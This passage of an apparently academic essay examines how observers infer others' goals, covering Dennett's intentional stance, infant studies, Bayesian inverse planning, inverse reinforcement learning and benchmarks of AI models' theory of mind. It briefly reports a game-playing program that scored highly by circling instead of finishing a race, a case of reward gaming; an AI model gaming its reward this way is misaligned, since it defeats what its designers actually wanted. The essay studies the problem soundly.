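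This seems a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it is less clear that it tells us what beliefs and intentions are. Lewis could agree that the pattern in people's behaviour is real and add that beliefs are the inner states that cause it. Dennett thought it likely that something in the brain roughly corresponds to the pattern, but he considered this a separate claim that might turn out to be false.

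If Dennett is right, there is less difference between predicting people and understanding them. Suppose an observer predicts what the woman at the locked door will do by treating her as a rational agent who wants to get in. The pattern the observer has found is what the woman's wanting to get in consists of, and the observer hasn't missed some further fact about what it is like for her. But an observer can also predict without understanding. Nozick's Martians know where the woman's hand will go next and may have no idea that she wants to get in. On Dennett's view, understanding her requires predicting her in a way that picks out what her various possible movements have in common.

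Dennett thought that beings who observe, predict and communicate must view themselves from the intentional stance. If so, anything that can use the stance well probably has beliefs and desires of its own, and perhaps intentions. Gauld and Shotter might then be right about which beings can understand intentions, but for the wrong reason, since these beings need not have learned what an intention is by having one.

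### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length and keep the ones in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The judge could ask about any subject and get a good answer.

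Suppose that the machine prints, "I'll tell you how the story ends once you've had a guess." If the judge assumes that it intends to do this, she will probably predict its behaviour correctly, because the programmers kept conversations in which people do what they say or explain why they didn't. Yet it is hard to believe that the machine has committed itself to anything, since it will just look up another line.

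Dennett's best reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge types only twenty remarks and has just 1,000 sensible options each time. The machine would need a stored reply for each of the 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, ways the conversation might go, which is roughly ten billion replies for every atom in the Earth. Dennett calls this growth combinatorial explosion. Since a brain is small but can deal with an almost unlimited range of new situations, he infers that it must represent the world much more compactly. The same should be true of any real machine that behaved as flexibly.

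He also argues that a system's states can be about something in particular only if the system has rich connections to the world. Somebody could rewire a simple thermostat to control the water in a tank equally well. But if we gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying its own fuel, it would be very hard to use for anything except heating a building. Block's machine has only a keyboard, so it would not detect a fire in the room. Its programmers could add cameras and list every possible scene, but this would make the table even larger.

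*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply, which is that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A defender of this reply has to find something wrong with what the machine does, even though it answers questions as an intelligent person would.

Block has a point even if nobody could build the machine, because he was asking what intelligence consists in, and for that the machine only has to be conceivable. Stich (2011) makes a similar point in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, using a concession of Dennett's. Dennett admitted that we would have to think again about some "people" if they turned out to be puppets controlled from Mars. But the puppets would be as predictable as ever, so by Dennett's own standard they should still have beliefs.

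Block and Stich seem to have shown that predictability isn't the whole of what we mean by belief or intention.

Dennett's point about size still matters in practice because nobody will ever encounter a lookup table that large. So if a system copes with a wide range of new situations, that is good evidence that it does more than look up answers.

### Whose idea of what is reasonable?

To use the intentional stance, an observer has to work out what it would be rational to do. As Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Dennett declined to define rationality, although he denied that it was the same as logical consistency. Steve's flatmate therefore has to rely on her own sense of what is reasonable. But then she seems to be asking what she would do in his place and attributing the answer to him, which is simulation.

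Stich developed this objection by looking at mistakes. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had unusual goals, and only later question his rationality. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. An observer who assumed the boy was perfectly rational could not describe what happened, because a perfectly rational agent would never get a sum wrong.

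Some mistakes are much easier to understand than others. Stich's Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied that the operation was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He remembers the instruction and sees the light, but says it just never occurred to him to order one. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed, yet we readily accept Oscar's excuse and look for a hidden motive behind Otto's. Stich thinks this is because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's, and that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal.

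Dennett granted that we learn from experience how people tend to go wrong, but insisted that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". He compared a theory that allowed for a fixed amount of error to a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Later, in a chapter of *Ten Neglected Classics of Philosophy*, he praised Jonathan Bennett for studying rationality from the outside instead of by introspection.

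Dennett is right that Stich could not have noticed the boy's mistake without knowing the correct change. But knowing the correct change doesn't tell him which wrong amount to expect. For that, he needs to know something about children or remember his own early struggles with arithmetic. Stich's account has trouble with people who reason better than the observer. A beginner watching a grandmaster expects better moves than she would make herself, so she can't be measuring him only against herself.

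In some chess endings, she could look up the best move in a published table and predict that he will play it. She would then be taking the intentional stance without any simulation. But most of life has no such tables, so she usually has to work out for herself what would be sensible. The objection therefore seems right in that she must be able to reason about what to do. Like Heal's observer, though, she may not need to be able to commit herself to the plans she considers.

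Dennett also appealed to evolution, which he thought had designed us to believe and want roughly what we should. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

Datteri uses a robot vacuum cleaner to separate attributing beliefs and desires from assuming rationality, which Dennett combined. Suppose two people both think the robot wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes it will do whatever is most rational. The other has only noticed that when it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Both expect it to turn towards the kitchen. But if a chair blocks the doorway, the first person can expect it to look for another way in, while the second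 needs another rule. People can therefore attribute beliefs and desires without assuming rationality. Datteri argues that they can also treat behaviour as the best way to reach a goal without attributing any mental states.

### Goals without minds

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that infants start by assuming that others are rational. Their paper *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the idea with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state, while "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome. Someone who gives the second kind of answer is taking what they call the teleological stance.

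The stance relates an action to a goal and to the physical constraints on the agent, such as walls and distances. According to the principle of rational action, an outcome explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to bring it about within those constraints. An observer who knows any two of the three can often work out the third. For example, if she knows the goal, she can predict a detour when she sees an obstacle, or guess that there is an obstacle she can't see when she sees a detour.

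*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the best-known evidence. In 1995, Gergely, Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large one, although the jump was more familiar. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with the obstacle behind it, rather than in its way, did not look longer at the jump afterwards. Later experiments found the same pattern at nine months.

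Infants also seem to infer goals that they never see an agent achieve. In another animation, a large ball chased a small one that slipped through a narrow gap, and the large ball had to go round. The 12-month-olds who watched never saw it catch the small ball, but they looked longer if it still took the detour once the gap was wide enough for both.

In 2002 Gergely and colleagues tested whether 14-month-olds take constraints into account when they imitate. Meltzoff had already found that most infants of this age copied an adult who switched on a light by touching it with his forehead. In the new version, the adult sometimes held a blanket round her shoulders with both hands. Only a minority of the infants who saw this used their own heads. Perhaps they understood that she had used her head because her hands were busy, and saw that they could use their own hands. But the blanket might also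 have distracted them from what she did with her head.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants in the 1995 experiment had attributed a goal to the circle, but denied that rationality was involved. In their view, infants expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when circumstances change. If its target moves to the right, it should not go left, and if a barrier disappears, it should stop jumping. They called this motor competence. They also objected that if infants attribute goals only to rational agents, they cannot conceive of an agent that pursues its goal badly, such as a little man who walks backwards to his destination, or who cleans his glasses on the way and doesn't look where he is going.

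The Premacks were right that the experiment gave no evidence that infants attribute beliefs. The 1995 paper had presented the infants as taking Dennett's intentional stance, but Csibra and Gergely's 1998 account does not require them to attribute any mental states. The Premacks have more difficulty explaining why infants who saw the small circle jump over nothing did not attribute a goal to it, even though it reached the large circle every time. They replied that no theory could predict which paths would lead infants to attribute a goal. The principle of rational action does predict this result, which is a point in its favour. But the principle is too strict as it stands, since people often take longer routes than they need to. One remedy is to make efficiency a matter of degree, as inverse planning does.

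Csibra and Gergely suggest that children later extend the teleological stance to cover minds. The original stance fails with Maxi, because going to the box is not an efficient way to get chocolate that is in the cupboard. The child can still assume that Maxi is rational if she judges his action by the world as he takes it to be. The goal then becomes something he wants, and the constraints become things he believes. She can also influence people in new ways. She could already stop someone from reaching the biscuits by standing in the way, and now she can tell him that the tin is empty.

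### Three solutions to one problem

Csibra and Gergely later compared this kind of reasoning with association and simulation. They treat finding a goal as an inverse problem, which means that the evidence fits many answers and the observer needs a further assumption to choose between them. For example, somebody pouring water into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or measure the water, and we can't tell which from the movement alone. Vision has the same difficulty, because many arrangements of objects could produce the same image on the retina. When we can't tell whether a shaded patch is a bump or a hollow, our visual system assumes that the light comes from above. The three methods of finding a goal each rely on a different assumption.

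| Method | What the observer assumes | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Similar actions lead to the same outcome as before | Quick guesses about routine actions | New actions, or actions with several usual effects |
| Simulation | The agent has similar abilities and preferences to the observer's | Predicting how a similar agent will pursue a known goal | Very different agents, or actions the observer has never performed |
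| Teleological reasoning | The agent pursues its goal efficiently | Working out new goals and the uses of unfamiliar tools | When the observer doesn't know the constraints, or has to be quick |

Running for a bus usually makes people sweat, so an observer who relies on association alone can't rule out sweating as the goal. An observer who uses teleological reasoning can rule it out, because there are easier ways to work up a sweat than sprinting towards a bus stop. The same reasoning can lead an observer to a goal they have never thought of. Csibra and Gergely imagine a friend who pours hot coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back and does the same with the other cup. This makes no sense until the observer notices that the coffee is getting cool enough to drink.

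They think people use all three methods together. An observer who sees a friend holding a jar of coffee might quickly guess by association that she is going to make some, then check this by asking whether her movements are a sensible way to do it. They consider it a mistake to ask which method is the real basis of understanding goals.

An observer can't identify an agent's goal by assuming efficiency unless she also limits which outcomes count as goals. Waving one's arm in a particular way is always the most efficient way to wave it in exactly that way, so every movement perfectly serves at least one goal. The lectern example raises the same problem. The observer needs some knowledge of what agents of this kind are likely to want, though this knowledge need not come from having had such goals herself.

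Teleological reasoning also gives her only goals, so it can't tell apart the two men at Anscombe's pump, who work the handle equally efficiently.

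## Computing a goal from observed behaviour

Inverse planning relaxes the assumption that agents are perfectly efficient by treating efficiency as a matter of probability. The observer asks how likely each possible goal would make the movements she has seen, and combines this with how likely she thought each goal was beforehand. The first part of the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

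P stands for probability, the bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is how probable the observer thinks a goal is before the agent acts. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. P(goal | actions) is how probable the goal is once she has seen the actions. She multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal on her list, then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

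To get the likelihoods she needs a planner, which is a procedure that takes a goal and a description of the surroundings and works out what to do. Most versions use a noisy-rational choice rule:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action now and then follows the best route. "exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent moves at random when β is 0 and almost never makes a mistake when β is large.

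### A printer and a coffee machine

A woman stands in a corridor with a printer at the right end and a coffee machine at the left. Each step costs 1. Suppose she wants the printer, which is five steps away. If she steps right, her total cost will be 5. If she steps left, she has spent 1 and is now six steps away, so the total will be 7. A step the wrong way therefore costs 2 more in total, wherever she is standing. With β = 1, the probability that she steps right is

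e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

If she wants coffee, the same calculation gives a step right a probability of 0.12. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals equally likely will therefore, after one step right, assign a probability of 0.88 to the printer being her goal. Each further step right multiplies the odds in favour of the printer by e², or about 7.4, so after two steps the probability is 0.98.

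The prior can make a large difference at first. If the woman fetches coffee nine times as often as she prints, her first step to the right raises the probability that she is going to the printer only from 0.10 to 0.45, and the second raises it to 0.86. The observer can also predict her next movement by averaging over the goals. With equal priors, after one step right, the chance of another step right is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

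If two goals make the observed actions equally likely, as with the two men at Anscombe's pump, the odds between them remain the prior odds.

Now suppose the woman takes three steps right and then one left. If her goal cannot change, the step left cancels one of the steps right, and the probability that she is heading for the printer is still 0.98. Most people would probably think she had changed her mind. The observer can allow for this by adding a probability, γ (gamma), that she picks her goal afresh after each step. With γ = 0.25, the printer's probability falls to 0.45. With γ = 1, only the latest step counts, and it falls to 0.12. A low γ captures a little of Bratman's point that intentions resist reconsideration, but not how the woman's plans fit together.

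### Comparing the calculation with people

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared models like these with human judgements. In the first experiment, 16 people watched films of a dot moving through a simple maze containing three lettered goals. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each of the 99 films paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

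Baker and colleagues tested four models. The first three are inverse planners. One assumes a single fixed goal, one allows the goal to change, and one allows subgoals on the way to a final goal. The fourth model is a simple rule based only on the latest step. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
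|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best inverse planner. The difference came mainly from films where the wall had a gap. When the alien went round the wall even though the gap was a shorter way to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even if the alien's latest step fitted both goals equally well. The simple rule rated the two goals about the same. People apparently considered the route the alien could have taken but didn't.

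An inverse planner could explain any path by positing enough subgoals, just as the teleological stance can find a goal for any movement. Bayes' rule limits this, because a goal with more parts has a lower prior probability. In the third experiment, as the subgoal model predicted, people attributed a subgoal when the alien made a large detour through the same spot from several starting points, but not when an obstacle explained the detour.

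No single model did best in all three comparisons. In each experiment, though, the model that best matched people also gave the aliens' paths the highest overall probability. Viewers may therefore have used the same reasoning to choose between kinds of goal as they used to choose between goals.

The correlations are impressive, but the observers did not have to work everything out themselves. The experimenters told them that the dots were agents and, in the first two experiments, marked every possible goal. People also walk through mazes very efficiently, so a model of an efficient walker is bound to be a fairly good model of a person.

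### Inferring rewards

Engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

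Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. For the woman in the corridor, the function might give −1 for every step and 0 once she is at the printer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods in 2000, which looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour would outscore the alternatives by as much as possible. Most later methods assume noisy rationality, as inverse planning does. A robot that had inferred the woman's reward function, instead of only copying her walk to the end of the corridor, could bring her printouts from another floor.

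Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best course of action. Further observation can remove some of the rest. If the woman might want either the printer or the window beside it, somebody can move the printer and see where she goes.

### Wanting one thing and planning badly

These methods assume that the agent plans reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer if she doesn't know how well the agent plans. To make her task as easy as possible, they supposed that she already knows what the agent would do in every situation. She only has to divide this behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions.

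The corridor shows why she can't. When β is −1, the choice rule makes worse actions more likely than better ones. For somebody who wants coffee, a step right is worth 2 less than a step left, so a perverse planner with β = −1 steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A woman with β = 1 who wants the printer steps right with the same probability. If the observer initially thinks β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, then after two steps right, the efficient printer-seeker and the perverse coffee-seeker each have a probability of 0.49, and the other two combinations have 0.01 each. The probability that the woman wants the printer is still 0.5, and more steps would not change it.

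Putting the coffee machine next to the printer would distinguish this coffee-seeker from the printer-seeker, because the coffee-seeker would then walk left. But no rearrangement would distinguish the printer-seeker from an agent whose reward function and planner are both reversed. This agent's reward function has the opposite sign for every number, so she enjoys walking and dislikes reaching the printer. Her planner looks for the least reward instead of the most. The two reversals cancel out, so she does what the printer-seeker would do in every arrangement.

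Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any observed behaviour there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. By this measure, reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs. Other absurd explanations are simpler still. In one, the woman's whole behaviour is written into the planner and she wants nothing. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she was going to do, and her planner chooses the largest reward available. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain enough information to specify it, and these two contain hardly anything else.

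A true explanation would also have to specify how she goes wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. This bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to give its size and the sizes of many others. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argued only informally that the true explanation is longer, though it is hard to see how it could be as short.

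A robot that inferred the reversed reward function would predict the woman's movements perfectly, but if it tried to help her, it would keep her away from the printer.

### What breaks the tie

Since neither behaviour nor simplicity is enough to identify the goal, the observer has to assume something about what people tend to want or how they tend to plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. If the observer gives perverse planners a prior of one in a thousand, seeing the woman take a few steps to the right will make her almost 99.9% sure that the woman wants the printer, but further steps can't raise her confidence above 99.9%.

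Lewis's account of mental states suggests a way to rule out perverse planners by definition. A state that regularly sent people away from coffee would not play the role of a desire for coffee, so it wouldn't be one. This seems right about the extreme case, but most bad planning is milder. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may want to stop and be bad at it, or may not much want to stop. Both descriptions use "want" in the ordinary way, so the definition rules out neither.

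The observer could ask the smoker, but speech is also behaviour. A sufficiently perverse speaker would deny wanting whatever she wanted, so the observer must assume that people mostly say what they mean. The theorem is about behaviour, so the observer might learn more by looking inside the agent. If the woman in the corridor were a robot, an engineer might be able to find where its program stores a destination and check whether the robot steers towards it.

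Sharing the target's nature could also break the tie. An observer who simulates can use her own planner without knowing how it works, even if it would be extremely hard to specify. Suppose a man writes down a large number and then offers a surprisingly high price for a box of chocolates. An observer who is also biased by such numbers may find that, in his place, she would offer as much even if she liked chocolate only mildly. If she had assumed noisy rationality instead, she would have concluded that he loves chocolate.

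This is a good argument for simulation, but an observer who is similar to the other agent can still get the wrong answer. Langer's office workers wanted much more for lottery tickets they had picked themselves. People don't usually foresee how much more, though presumably many would have done the same. Having a planner also doesn't enable the observer to identify which of its results are mistakes. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

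The assumption that breaks the tie also need not come from the observer's own case. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. Evolution might have supplied these directly. A programmer can supply the most important one, that β is positive, in a single line, though a full list of human biases would take far longer. So the theorem shows that an observer cannot work out people's wants from their behaviour without assumptions about how they plan, but it does not show that she must get those assumptions by being an agent herself, which is what Gauld and Shotter would need it to show.

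### Learning to predict agents from examples

An observer who only has to predict an agent's behaviour can avoid the problem of separating its wants from its planning. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict behaviour without giving it a planner. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour, and another summarises what the agent has done so far in the present situation. A third part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. Training adjusts all three parts until the predictions are good across many agents.

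In one experiment, agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four objects, and each agent had a favourite object. After processing an agent's path through one grid, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would head for in another. Rabinowitz and colleagues had not required the network to represent rewards, yet when they plotted its summaries of 100 agents, the summaries of agents with the same favourite lay close together.

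They then penalised a fifth of the agents heavily for moving, so those agents tended to go for whatever was nearest. ToMnet learned to treat a long detour to an object as much stronger evidence of a preference than a short trip. In a later experiment, with agents that were themselves neural networks, it distinguished two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that found its way by following the wall on its right and another that followed the wall on its left. ToMnet also passed a version of the false-belief test in which an agent's favourite object could move while the agent couldn't see it.

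Rabinowitz and colleagues note that an observer like ToMnet, which cannot itself cross a grid, need not be able to carry out the behaviour it predicts. It does need many examples from agents similar to those it will predict. A network trained on agents that nearly always made the same move predicted them better than it predicted agents that moved more randomly. In effect, a sample of how a particular population behaves replaces the assumption of rationality.

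In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) object that networks like ToMnet give no direct way to ask what an agent would do if it wanted something else. They trained a network on simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 places. The network first estimates which places a pedestrian likes and which ones the pedestrian believes are open, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. The researchers can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. When they replaced a desire to attend class with a desire for food, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that serve food.

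With half of a path visible, this network picked the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an inverse planner. With the whole path visible, the inverse planner was right 93.1% of the time and the network only 55.6%. The inverse planner had the advantage of a correct built-in assumption that the pedestrians took nearly the shortest route. The network's estimates of belief were not very accurate, and removing them changed its destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

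Doering and colleagues trained the network on the true beliefs and desires, which they knew because they had written the simulation. They do not claim that anyone could identify these states from behaviour alone, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also uses labels, taken from the cooking game Overcooked, to train a network to recognise a partner's intentions, which can be as simple as picking up an onion.

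Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict behaviour without inferring goals or beliefs. A driver, for example, can predict what a pedestrian on a crossing will do next without knowing where she is going. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short programs that might have produced the observed behaviour. It then applies Bayes' rule to the programs, just as an inverse planner applies it to goals. ROTE predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than the methods it was compared with, one of which inferred beliefs and goals. It also predicted people's moves in a simple building game as accurately as other people did.

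Some of the agents in these tests were running short programs that the researchers had written, which suits ROTE, but that doesn't explain its results with human players. ROTE's success suggests that an observer can predict much of an agent's behaviour using behaviour rules if she can invent new ones as she needs them. But some of these rules may also specify goals. For example, one agent searched the grid for every green block and planned routes to them, and a program that reproduces this behaviour will probably have to specify a goal.

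### Starting from one's own decisions

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, take the opposite approach from ToMnet and start from the observer's own decision-making, an idea they borrow from simulation theory, citing Gordon. They also ask how an observer can tell what is an agent, a question that most of this work leaves aside. An apple's movement alone doesn't rule out that it wanted to fall off the table, though nobody thinks it did. They propose counting something as an agent if the observer can predict its behaviour with a variation on the observer's own way of acting.

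The researchers first trained a program to collect three pieces of food on a 15-by-15 grid. It learned to represent the grid, predict the result of each move, and assign a value to that result. They copied these abilities into an observer, which then processed the movements of a second program that had learned a different game, reaching the lower-left edge. A decoy also moved randomly around the grid.

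The observer predicts what will happen next by calculating what each possible move would lead to and how much the other agent would value the result. Training then adjusts the copied abilities to improve the predictions, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. To test what the observer had learned, Kuhn and colleagues had it play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the program it had observed, so the decoy had not misled it.

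The experiment was small, with five runs and one decoy, and Kuhn and colleagues say they chose a starting agent similar to the target. They compared the observer with a random walk and with the target, but not with an identical observer that had no earlier experience, so the results don't show how much playing the food game first helped.

The system's designers ruled out perverse planners before it played any game, by giving it a rule for turning values into moves that always makes higher-valued moves more probable. The observer's own experience therefore does not rule them out, although the system appears to solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by taking the planner from the observer's own case and only the values from the other agent's behaviour. That experience could add knowledge of how moves change the grid and a first guess at what an agent might value.

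ToMnet learned from many agents, whereas this observer needed to observe only one, presumably because that agent was so much like itself. ToMnet would probably do better with a very different target if it had enough examples, though nobody has compared the two. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) recommends that a machine use its own thinking process to simulate an agent about which it has no evidence, and keep updating its model as it gains experience. This seems sensible when a household robot meets another robot of the same make, but it is riskier when the robot meets a person, because its own planner may predict people's behaviour poorly.

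### Is the planner a theory or a simulation?

Baker and colleagues set out to formalise a theory that people hold about agents, and one of them, Saxe, had earlier argued against simulation theory. They nevertheless accept that their model is also compatible with simulation theory, because the equations are the same whether an observer applies a general principle about how agents choose routes or runs the planner she uses to choose her own.

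If simulation has to reuse a mechanism that the observer also uses for her own decisions, whether inverse planning counts as simulation depends on what else the planner is used for. Suppose an engineer installs the same inverse planning program on a desktop computer and in a delivery robot. The robot also uses the planner to find its own way to the printer, so it is simulating the woman when it works out where she is going. The desktop computer has no movements of its own to plan, so its planner is part of a theory. Both machines would still assign the printer a probability of 0.88 after one step.

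Baker and colleagues suggested testing whether people simulate others or rely on general knowledge by measuring how observers themselves plan in some setting and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others there. Suppose some people in an office always take the long way to the printer to avoid the manager's door, while others walk straight past it. If they simulate, the first group should see nothing odd in a stranger who takes the long way, and the second should suspect that the stranger wants something other than the printer. If both groups interpret the stranger the same way, they are probably relying on general knowledge.

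The test requires a setting in which people plan differently from one another. Csibra and Gergely point out that teleological reasoning and simulation are hard to tell apart when the observer and the target are of the same kind, because an observer who imagines what she would do will usually imagine something efficient. The mazes in the 2009 experiments have this problem, since nearly everyone would take the same route through them.

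On either view, the observer must be able to plan a route to every goal on her list. The desktop computer can do this too, although it never intends to go anywhere. If its program understands the woman's goal, then understanding a goal requires the ability to plan but not to intend.

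## How well AI models infer goals, and by what means

The computer that works out where a woman in a corridor is heading relies on a planner that an engineer gave it. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has no such planner. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing, much of it about people doing things for reasons. A vision-language model also takes images, so researchers can show it what somebody is doing instead of describing it.

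Researchers first tested language models with stories like the one about Maxi. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), reports that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on some standard tests, including those of false belief and irony. But Cuzzolin mentions Tomer Ullman's finding that trivial changes to such tasks made models fail. More recent tests often use videos, pictures or records of actions, in which nobody states what the person wants.

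*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what a person wearing camera glasses would want a digital assistant to do. It uses 3,477 recordings from 348 people. In one scene, someone drops an object into a recycling bin and then has a different kind of object in front of them, and the right answer is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. When the four options were similar, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. On the full set of recordings, with easier options included, GPT-4.1 scored 88%.

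When GPT-4.1 had to come up with the goal itself, its score fell to 55%. Another language model marked the answers, giving full marks to any relevant goal and half marks to borderline ones, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. So the low score isn't just a penalty for thinking of a different but sensible request. An observer who sees Frank go into the café has to think of possible goals before she can compare them, whereas a multiple-choice question lists the possible goals for her.

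### Intentions and viewpoints

We can't tell from a high score how a model arrived at its answers. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by testing whether models can tell what people intend and whether they can take people's point of view. They reasoned that a model that can do only the first is probably relying on knowledge about minds and behaviour, as in theory-theory, and not on simulation.

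Gao and colleagues' test of intentions has 100 questions, each about one image, usually of an ambiguous everyday scene. Their test of viewpoints has 241 questions and adapts a task by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child walks round a model of three mountains and then picks the photograph that shows what somebody standing elsewhere can see. Four-year-olds typically pick their own view, and children generally become reliable at seven or eight. Gao and colleagues replaced the mountains with groups of three or four cans and the other person with a doll. The task tests what psychologists call level-2 perspective-taking, which is working out how something looks to another person, whereas level 1 is working out whether the person can see it at all.

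All 37 models that Gao and colleagues tested did better than chance (25%) on intentions, but none did better than chance (about 29%) on viewpoints. GPT-4o came close to the human level on intentions but did worse than most of the other models on viewpoints. Larger models tended to do better on intentions, where size accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, but size made almost no difference on viewpoints. Models' scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03).

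Gao and colleagues infer that understanding intentions may not require simulation and could rely entirely on knowledge. They also suggest that models built this way might never acquire level-2 perspective-taking.

They concede that the models had probably seen many pictures of everyday scenes during training and few of dolls looking at cans. They also give a reasonable answer to the worry that the models couldn't make out the cans. In that case the models should have guessed and scored around chance, but they scored well below it, as they would if they kept choosing the view from the camera.

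The inference from viewpoints to simulation is weaker, because an observer can simulate Frank's decision to go into the café without picturing how the door looks from where he is standing. Heal's observer, who thinks about bond prices to predict an investor's conclusions, needs no visual viewpoint. A model could therefore do very badly on the can problems and still predict decisions by reusing whatever it uses to solve practical problems itself.

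Children show a similar gap. In Meltzoff's study, 18-month-olds completed an act that an adult had tried and failed to do, years before children can pass the three mountains task. Gao and colleagues say that understanding intentions develops later than level-2 perspective-taking, which may be true of a more sophisticated understanding of intentions. The toddlers' success does not rule out that they were simulating the adult.

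Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, give a more specific reason for the failures. They showed 24 openly available models pictures of a card printed with characters, with a toy monkey on the far side. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from the camera's 90.4% of the time. They scored 26.1% when asked to rotate the characters with no monkey involved, where guessing would give 25%, and 10.3% when asked what the monkey saw. Models that were better at rotation were also better at working out the monkey's view (r = 0.75), but recognising that the views differed did not help.

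The 10.3% is hard to interpret because the design seems to contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back. Yet when the camera sees a "d", they count "p" as what the monkey sees, which would be right only if the card lay flat between the camera and the monkey. The score for rotation alone doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that many models fail at viewpoints because they are bad at rotating shapes, which has little to do with whether they simulate anybody's reasoning.

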